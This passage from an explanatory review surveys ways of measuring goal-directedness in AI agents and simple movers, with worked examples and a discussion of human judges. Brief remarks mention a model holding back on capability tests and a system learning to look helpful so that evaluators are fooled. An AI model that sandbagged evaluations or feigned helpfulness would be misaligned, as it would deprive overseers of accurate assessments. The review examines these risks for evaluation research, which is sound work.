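An agent might do well on some grids out of habit, for example because it tends to move up and to the right. To check for this, the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. They found no significant difference in any measure across 300 pairs of grids, so a preference for particular directions doesn't explain the agent's success.

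They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were steps towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers don't report how often it took that route without the key there, so part of this preference may be for the route itself.

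Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent followed an instruction in their prompt too readily. The instruction, marked "Important", is that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and it appears even when there is no door.

Someone who watched the agent collect a useless key, and who reasoned like the subgoal model from the 2009 experiments, might conclude that the agent wanted the key. Checking against the assigned goal can't show that this observer is wrong, because that goal is only what the experimenter asked for, and the system may pursue other goals too. Everitt and colleagues give the example of models trained to keep their answers short, which could conflict with doing a task carefully.

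### Looking for the goal inside the model

A bad move may be sensible for an agent that has the wrong picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues looked for the agent's picture using *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes classified each square as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. The better of two probes was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide, where a simpler, linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The better probe rarely missed the agent or the goal, but tended to mark several neighbouring squares as well. Its best estimate of either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

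After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy at reading the map dropped from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

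The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, and the researchers don't estimate how many. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged across grid sizes). The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

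A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all the layers together did change the move, but that overwrites everything the model has computed about the grid, which is close to giving it a different grid.

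Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. They gave it lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output indicates which sub-task comes next. Descriptions generated from this output matched the code that followed about 60% of the time when the output was read at the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time when it was read at the indentation of the new line. When the researchers transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same sub-task up to 96% of the time.

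This is better evidence than the grid probes provide, because it shows that the internal state affects what the model does. Another language model graded the matches, however, and accepted partial ones. The sub-tasks were also already in the prompt, so the state may represent the next instruction rather than a goal the model would find another way to reach if something blocked it. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size do not reliably persist when they meet obstacles.

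Internal evidence can therefore show that a system represents something and, if a transplant works, that the representation guides its actions. Researchers still have to decide which representations count as goals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the results of such methods depend on how researchers interpret the internal states.

### What the agent could have done

Everitt and colleagues proposed an alternative to MEG that takes ability into account. Their measure divides an agent's gain over random choice by the gain it could make if it fully used its capabilities.

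In their two-block tower task, the agent can choose from up to five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, with all heights equally likely, so with five blocks a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Here are two invented agents:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average it could achieve | 16 cm | 17.5 cm |
| Average it does achieve | 16 cm | 16.25 cm |
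| Goal-directedness | 1 | 0.5 |

The weak agent builds shorter towers but gets the maximum score, because it does as well as it can. The researchers intended this, though it makes the scores of very weak agents unstable. If an agent could achieve only 15.1 cm at best, a one-millimetre drop in its average would lower its score from 1 to 0.

The instrument for measuring the blocks has a typical error of 10% of their height. One reading of a 7.5 cm block is typically off by about 0.75 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.25 cm. The other three tasks were:

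- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** also build the towers, despite a 20% chance that each action is replaced by a random one, and occasional irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness but seemed to fall slightly short on the tower and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but added "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower.

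The scores clearly differed from performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on the plan-and-execute task, though no model did it perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its capabilities allowed.

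A low score could also mean that a model performs poorly in long conversations. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the sub-tasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main problem.

A model may hold back on the capability tests, and this possibility casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. Everitt and colleagues treat the number of readings a model takes in the measuring test as a sign of its goal-directedness. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that a model is trying as hard as it can.

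A low score means that the model did worse on the whole task than its results on the parts would predict. This is good evidence of a lack of effort only if the model can see how the parts fit together. An agent that could do every step but didn't think ahead, like the short-sighted planners in the gem mazes, would score low for lack of ability rather than lack of effort. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though on three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

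### The reward used in training

Another possible ground truth is how a system came to behave as it does. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) produced policies by choosing actions at random, by finding good policies for rewards spread across the whole environment, and by doing the same for *sparse* rewards, which are present in only a few places. They consider the sparse-reward policies the most goal-directed, since an agent has to look further ahead to collect such rewards.

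They then trained a classifier to tell how a policy had been produced. If random and reward-based policies are equally common, the score is

G = P(policy | reward) / P(policy | random) = P(reward | policy) / (1 − P(reward | policy))

If the classifier gives a policy an 80% probability of coming from a reward, the policy therefore scores 4. The scores are odds, as in *Agents and Devices*, but the researchers don't have to list particular goals.

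In small MDPs with ten states and four actions, the best clue for telling random policies from reward-based ones was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The results were inconclusive in Taxi, the game about carrying a passenger across a grid. In one test, the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals, which the researchers count as evidence against the classifier.

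They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving feedback on every token or on only one or ten tokens per text. A classifier could identify the kind of feedback from a model's internal activity with over 70% accuracy, and it also worked on models trained on a different set of problems. The labels are certain because the researchers did the training themselves. But they did not show that sparse feedback had made the models pursue anything, so the classifier may detect only a side effect of the training method.

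Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish outside toy examples. We can know from a training reward which behaviour the training favoured, but not whether the system learned to pursue that reward, something else that earned the same reward in training, or no goal at all.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that doesn't require knowing the goal in advance. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

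Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, or the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, also with a 0.70 probability of getting the cheese. If both change, going right is best again. A mouse that is after cheese should switch sides once it has learned about the changes, while a mouse that always goes right will not, even if it was getting just as much cheese before. MEG can give a fixed routine like this the highest score when the routine happens to be the best one.

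The test can also separate ends from means, which MEG can't do. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, while a mouse that likes being on the right will keep adjusting.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents learn about each change and always respond in the best way. The procedure can therefore miss an agent that doesn't notice a change or plans badly. The result also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. A reader commented on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* that researchers often can't directly change the mechanisms that the procedure requires them to vary.

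A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together would pass, since the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is.

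A language model can respond to a new description of its situation without further training, so it might pass the test on its own. The grid study's experiments with keys come close to testing this. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in every run when the key opened a door, but in only 17% of runs when the key did nothing. Its behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful, though a simple rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door on the map" would produce a similar difference.

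A stricter test would change what the moves do, for example by telling the model that LEFT now moves it right. If the model adapted, that would show that its choices depend on their consequences. If it walked into a wall, the researchers would still have to find out whether it was not trying to reach the goal or had failed to work out how.

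## The same walk scored by three methods

Inverse planning, MEG and the program of Orseau and colleagues all calculate how probable a series of moves would be if the mover had a given goal. Inverse planning compares that probability with the probability under other goals, MEG with the probability under random choice, and the program with the probability under a reactive rule. An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

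A dot starts at S in a long, empty corridor, with goal A at the right end and goal B at the left:

```
B . . . . . . . . . . . . S . . . . . . . . . . . . A
```

It makes ten moves, each one step left or right, and reaches neither end. Here are three walks it might take:

| Walk | Moves |
|---|---|
| wavering | RRRRLRRRRL |
| straight | RRRRRRRRRR |
| alternating | RLRLRLRLRL |

Because the corridor is empty, the best move towards A is always to the right and the best move towards B is always to the left. If a dot pursues one goal and slips at a constant rate, each step is therefore like a flip of a biased coin. Each method compares that coin with something different.

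### Goal A against goal B

Suppose that the dot steps towards its goal with probability 0.8. A wrong step has to be undone, which adds two moves to the trip, so this is a softmax dot with β at 0.69. Each step right is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the goal is A, and each step left is 4 times as probable if it is B. With equal priors, the odds are

odds of A over B = 4^(steps right − steps left)

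The wavering walk has eight steps right and two left, which gives odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favor of A. The straight walk gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. The alternating walk has five steps each way, so the odds are even.

Even odds can mean that both goals explain the path well or that neither does. The calculation gives A and B 50% each for the alternating walk, but the walk's probability under either goal is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 9,500. A fair coin would produce the same walk with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so random choice explains it about nine times better than either goal.

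"Goal A" is also shorthand for reaching A, reaching the square before A or simply going right, which all predict the same ten steps. This is a small example of the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise about goals that differ only in detail.

The huge odds depend on the assumption that the dot's goal never changes. Baker and colleagues' model M2 allows the goal to change. With γ at 0.25, the probability that the dot's current goal is A is 95% after nine steps of the wavering walk. The last step, to the left, cuts that to 57%. On the straight walk, the probability levels off at about 95%.

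### A goal against random choice

For MEG, let the utility be the dot's final displacement, meaning its steps right minus its steps left. A step right always adds 1, whatever came before, so the softmax planner goes right with the same probability throughout. For the wavering walk, the calculation is:

1. Choose the β at which the planner's average displacement matches the dot's. The dot went right 80% of the time, so the planner must too, and β is again 0.69.
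2. Add up the log probabilities of the moves under that planner: 8 × log 0.8 + 2 × log 0.2 = −5.00.
3. Do the same for random choice: 10 × log ½ = −6.93.
4. Subtract. The score is 1.93 nats (units of natural logarithm), out of a possible 6.93.

On the straight walk, the best planner always goes right and predicts every move with certainty, so the score is the maximum, 6.93. On the alternating walk, the best planner goes right half the time, which is the same as choosing at random, so the score is zero.

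MacDermott and colleagues define the score for a policy, so a single walk gives only a rough estimate of it. A dot that tossed a fair coin for every move would go the same way eight or more times, and so score at least 1.93, on about 11% of its ten-step walks. It would score 6.93 on only 1 walk in 512.

The alternating walk scores zero because the target is displacement. If the utility instead rewarded the dot for being on its starting square or the square to the right, each of the ten moves would be the single best choice, and the walk would score the full 6.93. Few people would think of that utility before seeing the walk, but a search for the best utility function over squares could find it.

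Inverse planning can produce the same comparison with an extreme goal prior, under which the dot draws a new goal before every step. The dot then goes right with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½, so in this corridor it moves like a dot with no goal.

### A goal against a reactive rule

Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1 instead of choosing the best one. With two actions and ten moves, their agent formula becomes

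P(moves | goal) = 1 / [11 × C(10, k)]

where k is the number of steps towards the goal. For the wavering walk and goal A, k is 8 and C(10, 8) is 45, so the probability is 1/495. Goal B has a k of 2, and C(10, 2) is also 45, so the average over the two goals is 1/495 as well.

The device in this example responds only to its last move, and the first step, which has no last move, gets a context of its own. With two actions, the probability for each context is (steps right)! × (steps left)! / (total + 1)!. The wavering walk gives:

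| Context | Steps right | Steps left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| first step | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| after a step right | 6 | 2 | 1/252 |
| after a step left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The product is 1/1,008. With equal priors for agent and device,

P(agent) = (1/495) / (1/495 + 1/1,008) = 0.67

The straight walk has probability 1/11 on the agent side and 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 on the device side, so P(agent) is 0.65. The alternating walk has probability 1/(11 × 252) = 1/2,772 on the agent side. On the device side it has probability 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/60, because the device quickly learns to reverse its last move, so P(agent) is 0.02.

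| | Wavering | Straight | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of A over B | 4,096 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | even |
| MEG (maximum 6.93) | 1.93 | 6.93 | 0 |
| P(agent) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

### Why going straight doesn't help

It seems odd that the dot which never slips gets the highest possible MEG but a slightly lower probability of being an agent than the dot that wavers. Comparing both of Orseau and colleagues' explanations with random choice shows why:

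| Probability of the walk, relative to random choice | Wavering | Straight | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2.1 times | 93 times | 0.4 times |
| Device | 1.02 times | 51 times | 17 times |

A straight walk is much stronger evidence of a goal than a wavering one when the only alternative is random choice. But a device that repeats its last move would also walk straight, so straightness supports the device explanation slightly more than the goal explanation. MEG doesn't include such a device as an alternative, so it counts the whole gain from straightness as evidence of a goal.

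A longer corridor would barely raise P(agent) for the straight walk. For a straight walk of T steps, the agent side gives 1/(T + 1) and the device side gives 1/(2T). The odds for an agent are therefore 2T/(T + 1), which is always below 2 to 1, so P(agent) stays below 2/3 however long the walk is. For the wavering dot, P(agent) is already just above 2/3 after ten steps.

Even the straight dot's small advantage comes from giving the first step a separate context. If the observer treats that step as though it followed a step right, P(agent) is exactly 0.50 for the straight walk and 0.59 for the wavering walk. The wavering walk still scores higher, but the straight walk no longer gives any evidence of an agent.

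Wavering also doesn't make the dot look like an agent for long. If the dot repeated the pattern RRRRL for 100 steps, the device's predictions would adjust to the fact that two steps left never come in a row. The odds would then be almost 5 to 1 in favour of a device, even though 80% of the steps would still be towards A.

The order of the steps also affects P(agent), but not the other two scores. In a fourth walk, RRRRRRRRLL, the dot turns late. This walk has the same totals as the wavering walk, so the odds of A over B are still 4,096 to 1 and MEG is still 1.93. But the device gives it a probability of 1/288, and P(agent) drops from 0.67 to 0.37.

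Every agent in the corridor is also a device. For example, an agent that wants A and slips 20% of the time is a device that goes right 80% of the time, whatever its last move was. P(agent) therefore compares a description with one unknown number, the error rate, to a more flexible description with three. The agent description gets the higher probability when the extra flexibility isn't needed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by starting with a well-defined class of each. The corridor is an extreme case of this overlap. In a maze with walls, the best move changes from square to square, so a rule that depends only on the last move often can't reproduce it.

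### Which goal, and whether there is one

MEG and the agent side of Orseau and colleagues' program both score goals A and B equally on each of these walks. MEG ignores the sign of the utility, so the wavering dot scores 1.93 for B as well as for A, even though it ended six squares to the right. The agent formula scores the goals equally because it allows error rates up to 1, and a dot with goal B that goes the wrong way 80% of the time has the same step probabilities as a dot with goal A that goes the wrong way 20% of the time.

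The symmetry is exact only because there are two actions. In the original grid, the triangle could move in four directions, so the agent formula divides the probability of a mistake among up to three wrong moves. If each of ten moves were the only best move for the red balloon and a wrong move for the blue one, together they would favour red by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

Suppose the observer rules out error rates above ½. On the agent side, the odds of A over B become about 30 to 1 for the wavering walk and 2,047 to 1 for the straight one. These odds are lower than those from inverse planning because the observer still doesn't know the error rate. But P(agent) doesn't change, because every prediction that used to come from an incompetent dot with one goal now comes from a competent dot with the other, and the average over the two goals stays the same.

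The probability of a goal can also change while the odds of A over B stay the same. If the observer keeps the agent formula but replaces the device with random choice, that probability rises from 0.65 to 0.99 for the straight walk and from 0.02 to 0.27 for the alternating walk.

So one can change the answer to either question without changing the other. If a model matches people's judgments about which end the dot is heading for, that is little evidence that it would also match their judgments about whether the dot is heading anywhere.

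A signed score shows which direction the dot favoured, but it still doesn't compare the goal with a rival. In the signed version of MEG that MacDermott and colleagues mention, the wavering walk scores +1.93 for A and −1.93 for B. The measure of Everitt and colleagues is already signed. If the dot was able to go right every time, the wavering walk scores 6/10 = 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. If earlier tests had suggested that the dot could go right on only eight steps out of ten, the straight walk would score 10/6, or 1.67, for A. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the system can do.

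### Ratings that would separate the methods

Everything the formulas imply about human ratings of these walks is a prediction, not data. "Which end is it heading for?" would be a poor question for testing the two measures, since neither gives an answer here. Researchers could instead ask separate groups of people to compare a goal with different alternatives:

| Question | Predicted order, most goal-like first |
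|---|---|
| Is it trying to get somewhere, or moving at random? (MEG) | straight, then wavering and late turn equally, then alternating |
| Is it trying to get somewhere, or following a fixed rule? (P(agent)) | wavering and straight about equally, then late turn, then alternating |

People's ratings would hardly show the difference between 0.67 and 0.65. The useful test is whether people rate the straight walk far above the wavering one, as MEG does, or about the same. The wavering and late-turn walks are another test because MEG scores them equally and P(agent) does not. If people rate them equally, that wouldn't be fully conclusive evidence for MEG, since they may think the late-turning dot has a goal and has changed its mind.

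Participants could also predict the eleventh step. The chance that it is to the right would be:

| Basis of the prediction | Wavering | Straight | Alternating | Late turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning, fixed goal | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| MEG's best planner | 80% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Agent | 75% | 92% | 50% | 75% |
| Device | 67% | 91% | 83% | 33% |

The straight walk is nearly useless here, because everyone should expect another step right. The alternating walk is more useful, but a person who expects the pattern to continue might think the dot is a wind-up toy or that it is pacing on purpose. Similarly, a planner that allows changes of goal gives 38% for the late turn, close to the device's 33%. Researchers would need to ask for a reason as well as a prediction.

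The alternating walk is also where all three methods could be most wrong about people's judgments. When Schachner and Carey asked whether Tim's movements in the empty scene were intentional or accidental, all 102 viewers chose "intentional". A plain dot looks less like an agent than Tim did, so it might not get the same response. If it did, people would confidently see an intention in a walk with a MEG of zero and a P(agent) of 0.02.

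Some evidence suggests that the choice of alternative affects people as it affects the formulas. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, studied what people think produces a series with two possible outcomes, such as XX000XX. Participants gave nearly 1,000 explanations for 36 series, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand*, and almost all fell into four categories: chance, human performance, traits and preferences, and periods such as spells of rain.

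In a later experiment, participants choosing between human performance and chance favoured human performance when the outcomes seldom alternated and chance when they often did. When the alternative was "some other process" instead of chance, participants were more likely to choose human performance as alternation increased.

The straight dot never changes direction, the wavering dot changes at 3 of 9 opportunities, and the alternating dot changes at all 9. By analogy, people might call the alternating walk random when chance is the only alternative, even though the walk is regular. The analogy is loose because "human performance" in these experiments meant things like a basketball player's shots, and a missed shot isn't a step towards another goal.

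It would also help to have people rate whether each walk looks random or regular. *Randomness as Inference* models such judgments as a statistical comparison between random and regular processes. In the corridor, one such comparison is between the device and random choice, and it doesn't involve goals. The odds for a regular process are 51 to 1 for the straight walk, 17 to 1 for the alternating walk and about even for the wavering walk. If people's ratings of agency followed that order, people would probably be responding to regularity, and a measure could match their ratings well without detecting the pursuit of a goal.

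## Whether human judgments should be the standard

If people did see a purpose in the alternating walk, researchers could change the formulas that score it so low, or they could conclude that people see purposes too readily. The right choice depends on how reliable people are as judges of goals, and on what it means for something to have a goal.

No published study seems to have compared people's ratings of whether something has a goal with either MEG or the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate, though one experiment comes fairly close.

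### The nearest comparison so far

In *A unified psychological space for human perception of physical and social events*, Shu, Peng and colleagues (2021) simulated two dots in a room with one exit. Some dots were agents, which pushed themselves towards the exit or tried to keep the other dot in. Others were objects, which bounced off each other or were joined by an invisible rod, spring or rope. Thirty students each watched 425 videos lasting 1 to 1.5 seconds and judged whether each showed two people, a person and an object, or two objects.

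The researchers gave each dot an intention index:

intention index = max over goals of log [P(movement | goal) / P(movement | random motion)]

This is close to MEG with a list of two goals. The main difference is that the model learns from examples how a dot with each goal moves, whereas MEG computes this with a softmax planner. A second index measures how badly simple physics predicts the movement. A classifier that used both indices had a correlation of 0.787 with people's average answers, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.728 between people. A neural network trained on the same examples had a correlation of only 0.344.

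The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the intention index would do alone. The index was also given the only two goals an agent could have, through 50 examples of each made with the same simulator. The correlation covers 450 of the 850 videos and leaves out those in which two agents pushed themselves less often. As a cover story, the students imagined that they worked for a security company and were watching camera footage.

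People mistakenly answered "two people" more often when a rod or spring connected the objects than when the objects simply collided. Among the purely physical scenes, those with a rod also had the highest intention index. The index did well on these videos if human judgments are the standard, but if the simulator is the standard, both the human answers and the index erred toward intention.

Shu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Partitioning the Perception of Physical and Social Events*, had already described what appears to be the same experiment with a much simpler index, the average cosine of the angle between a dot's movement and the direction of its goal. That index also helped separate the videos in line with people's answers, so matching those answers is weak evidence for any particular formula.

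### Reasons to ask people

The concept of a goal comes from everyday life, so a measure of goals has to agree with people's judgments about clear cases. If a formula gave a high score to a falling stone and a low one to a woman hunting for her keys, nobody would conclude that stones have goals. The formula would be measuring something else. But a measure that gets the clear cases right can still correct people's judgments about less clear ones, such as thermostats. Biologists similarly corrected people who called whales fish, and they were still talking about fish because they agreed that herring and cod were fish.

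First impressions may also differ from considered judgments. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say their wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but add that it seems to lose its agency once someone describes it with a simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". If other people react the same way, they would take back a rating they made before hearing the rule.

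Onlookers' ratings aren't necessarily the best way to measure goal-directedness, even though the concept comes from everyday life. Psychologists who study goal-directedness in people often measure persistence instead. Everitt and colleagues mention tests that score people on how long they keep trying when the same reward takes more and more work, or when they have to make words from a set of letters that sometimes has no solution. By that standard, MEG is wrong about impossible anagrams, as it is about the mouse searching for absent cheese, because it gives a score of zero however long the person persists.

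A second argument is that people understand agents well. Burger and Jara-Ettinger found in *Mental inference* that people who watched a few seconds of moving shapes could accurately infer what kind of mind an agent had. *Beyond rationality* reports that people also quickly learn an individual agent's habitual extra movements and discount them when interpreting its actions. For example, if someone sways at every step, an onlooker soon ignores the swaying and notices only an unusual detour. A measure that compares each move with the shortest route would count every sway as a mistake. If it disagreed with people about such a walker, it would make more sense to correct the measure than to reject their judgment.

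But people have gained this skill mostly from watching other people and animals. Quillien and Taylor-Davies propose that the ways we read minds are optimised to predict well with limited mental effort. If so, people rely on shortcuts, which could fail for a system unlike anything they have met. The proposal also suggests that people should be better at predicting what something will do next than at rating how goal-directed it is, since in everyday life they constantly find out whether their predictions were right but almost never whether such ratings were.

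Ratings are also easy to collect and finely graded. Shu and colleagues collected 12,750 judgments in sessions of about half an hour. Adding participants makes an average more precise, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most people make.

It is also unclear what such ratings measure. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) investigates the idea that people prefer to attribute beliefs that explain behaviour well, which depends on how accurate, informative and causally relevant the beliefs are. If the same is true of goals, a low rating could mean that a goal is probably real but not worth mentioning. For example, someone walking to the shops wants to stay upright, but few people would mention that goal to explain the walk.

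### What can mislead a human judge

People readily see purposes in simple moving shapes, and their beliefs about a thing affect what they see in it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants read ironic remarks from a person or an AI companion. When a remark didn't literally fit the situation, they were less likely to think it was meant ironically if it came from the AI, and more likely to think the AI had misunderstood. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* describes a similar tendency to give more weight to a gaze that seems to come from a sentient being.

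A shift of this kind needn't be a mistake, because background knowledge is evidence too. In the formula of Orseau and colleagues, it belongs in the prior, which they set at 0.5. With other priors, the walks in the corridor would have these probabilities of coming from an agent:

| Walk | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wavering | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| straight | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
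| alternating | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds for every walk by nine, so their order stays the same. To find out whether a cover story affects people in the same way, researchers could show the same clips to two groups and tell the story to only one. If it does, they could measure the effect and remove it. If the story instead changes the order of the clips, it has changed how people interpret the movement, and no simple correction would work.

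A more serious objection is that people may miss the goals of unfamiliar systems, which are the ones safety researchers most need to detect. In Shu and colleagues' least animated videos, each agent pushed itself towards its goal only once every 750 milliseconds, or once or twice per video, and participants often mistook agents for objects. The intention index fell too, so the problem was partly a lack of evidence. A system that pursued a goal over months, through thousands of small changes to files, would give an onlooker just as little evidence at any one moment. A formula could add up that evidence, and disagreeing with people who had no tool to do the same would not be a reason to mark it down.

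### How people judge AI systems

AI systems are an obvious test case for these worries, and recent research gives some support to both sides. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally attribute moderate agency to language models, more than to simple voice assistants such as Alexa but less than to more autonomous systems. That order is sensible, and a measure that reversed it would need a good explanation.

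Other findings suggest caution about using human judgments as the standard. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them, especially when a system produces language and responds to what people do. The same person might therefore say that a chatbot is trying to change the subject and also that it has no goals. A researcher who heard only one of these statements would be misled about what the person thinks. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, add that ordinary people often differ from experts in how they attribute mental states such as emotions to these systems.

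People may also hold an AI system more responsible for an outcome than its human user. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a scenario involving both. They rated the AI as more of a cause and more to blame than the user, and as better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 on average, against 38.1 for the user). Participants read only one scenario and answered questions about responsibility, so the results don't show that they thought the AI had a goal of its own.

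People who can interact with a system can test it as well as watch it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants systematically tested what a chatbot called Day could do. One invented a story about a Spider-Man who was a Confederate president, then went back to normal conversation to see whether Day would question the story. These participants were testing abilities more than goals, but their method resembles the one Kenton and colleagues recommend, of changing the situation to see whether the system adapts. Ratings from people who have had a chance to test a system this way might deserve more weight than ratings from people who have only watched a film.

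None of these studies had an independent way to establish whether the AI had a goal, so they can't show how often people were right. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls the question of whether such attributions are well grounded one of the central open questions in cognitive science. Asking experts wouldn't settle that question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether language models intend to communicate. Montemayor says that GPT-3 doesn't, because it has no communicative goals or motivations. Attah replies that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. They partly disagree about what an intention is, and a survey of experts would mix that disagreement with any disagreement about the systems.

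### When agreement is circular

Testing measures of goal-directedness against human judgments is partly circular, because the measures share much of their mathematics with a model built to reproduce those judgments. However, the charge of circularity also confuses a model of the person judging with a model of what is being judged.

Baker and colleagues use the formula to describe what an onlooker expects an agent to do, so human ratings are the right test of it, even if onlookers are often wrong. In MEG, the formula describes how a system would act if it pursued a goal. Human ratings test this only if the raters are right about the system. Similarly, a model that perfectly reproduced an unreliable forecaster's predictions would be no better than the forecaster at predicting rain.

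Suppose there are 100 clips, half of agents and half of objects, and people are right about 80 of them. Three measures might compare with people as follows:

| Measure | Clips it gets right | Clips on which it agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | 100 | 80 |
| makes mistakes unrelated to people's | 80 | 68 |
| makes the same mistakes as people | 80 | 100 |

If agreement with people were the standard, the measure that copies their mistakes would beat the one that makes none.

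Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, show that people and the inverse planning model can make the same mistakes. They searched for movements that would lead the model of helping and hindering to infer that a robot was helping another character. When they showed the animations to 98 people, an average of 73% said that the robot was helping. Only 6% said so when the robot had the goal of helping and simply followed the best plan for it, often because the robot had no reason to interact with the other character. In another test, the researchers optimised a character's movements so that it would seem to be pulling a heavy box. Of 35 viewers, 69% thought the box was heavier than one that weighed five times as much.

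This result supports inverse planning as a model of human psychology, since animations that led the model to infer a goal also led people to infer it. But it is a problem for using the model to check a system's actual goals. A system that had learned to look helpful could be rated helpful by both the model and a panel of human judges, so their agreement would add little reassurance. The 6% figure is weaker evidence against human judges, because a helper that has nothing to do gives no sign of its goal.

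Agreement between a measure and human judgments is more informative when the shared formula doesn't guarantee it, as with the straight and wavering walks, which MEG and the formula of Orseau and colleagues rank differently. Agreement is also informative when researchers set the measure's parameters before collecting ratings, or when people use evidence the measure lacks and still reach the same answer.

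Disagreement can be more useful still. In the gem mazes, it exposed the softmax model's trouble with agents that plan badly.

### What philosophers' answers would mean for ratings

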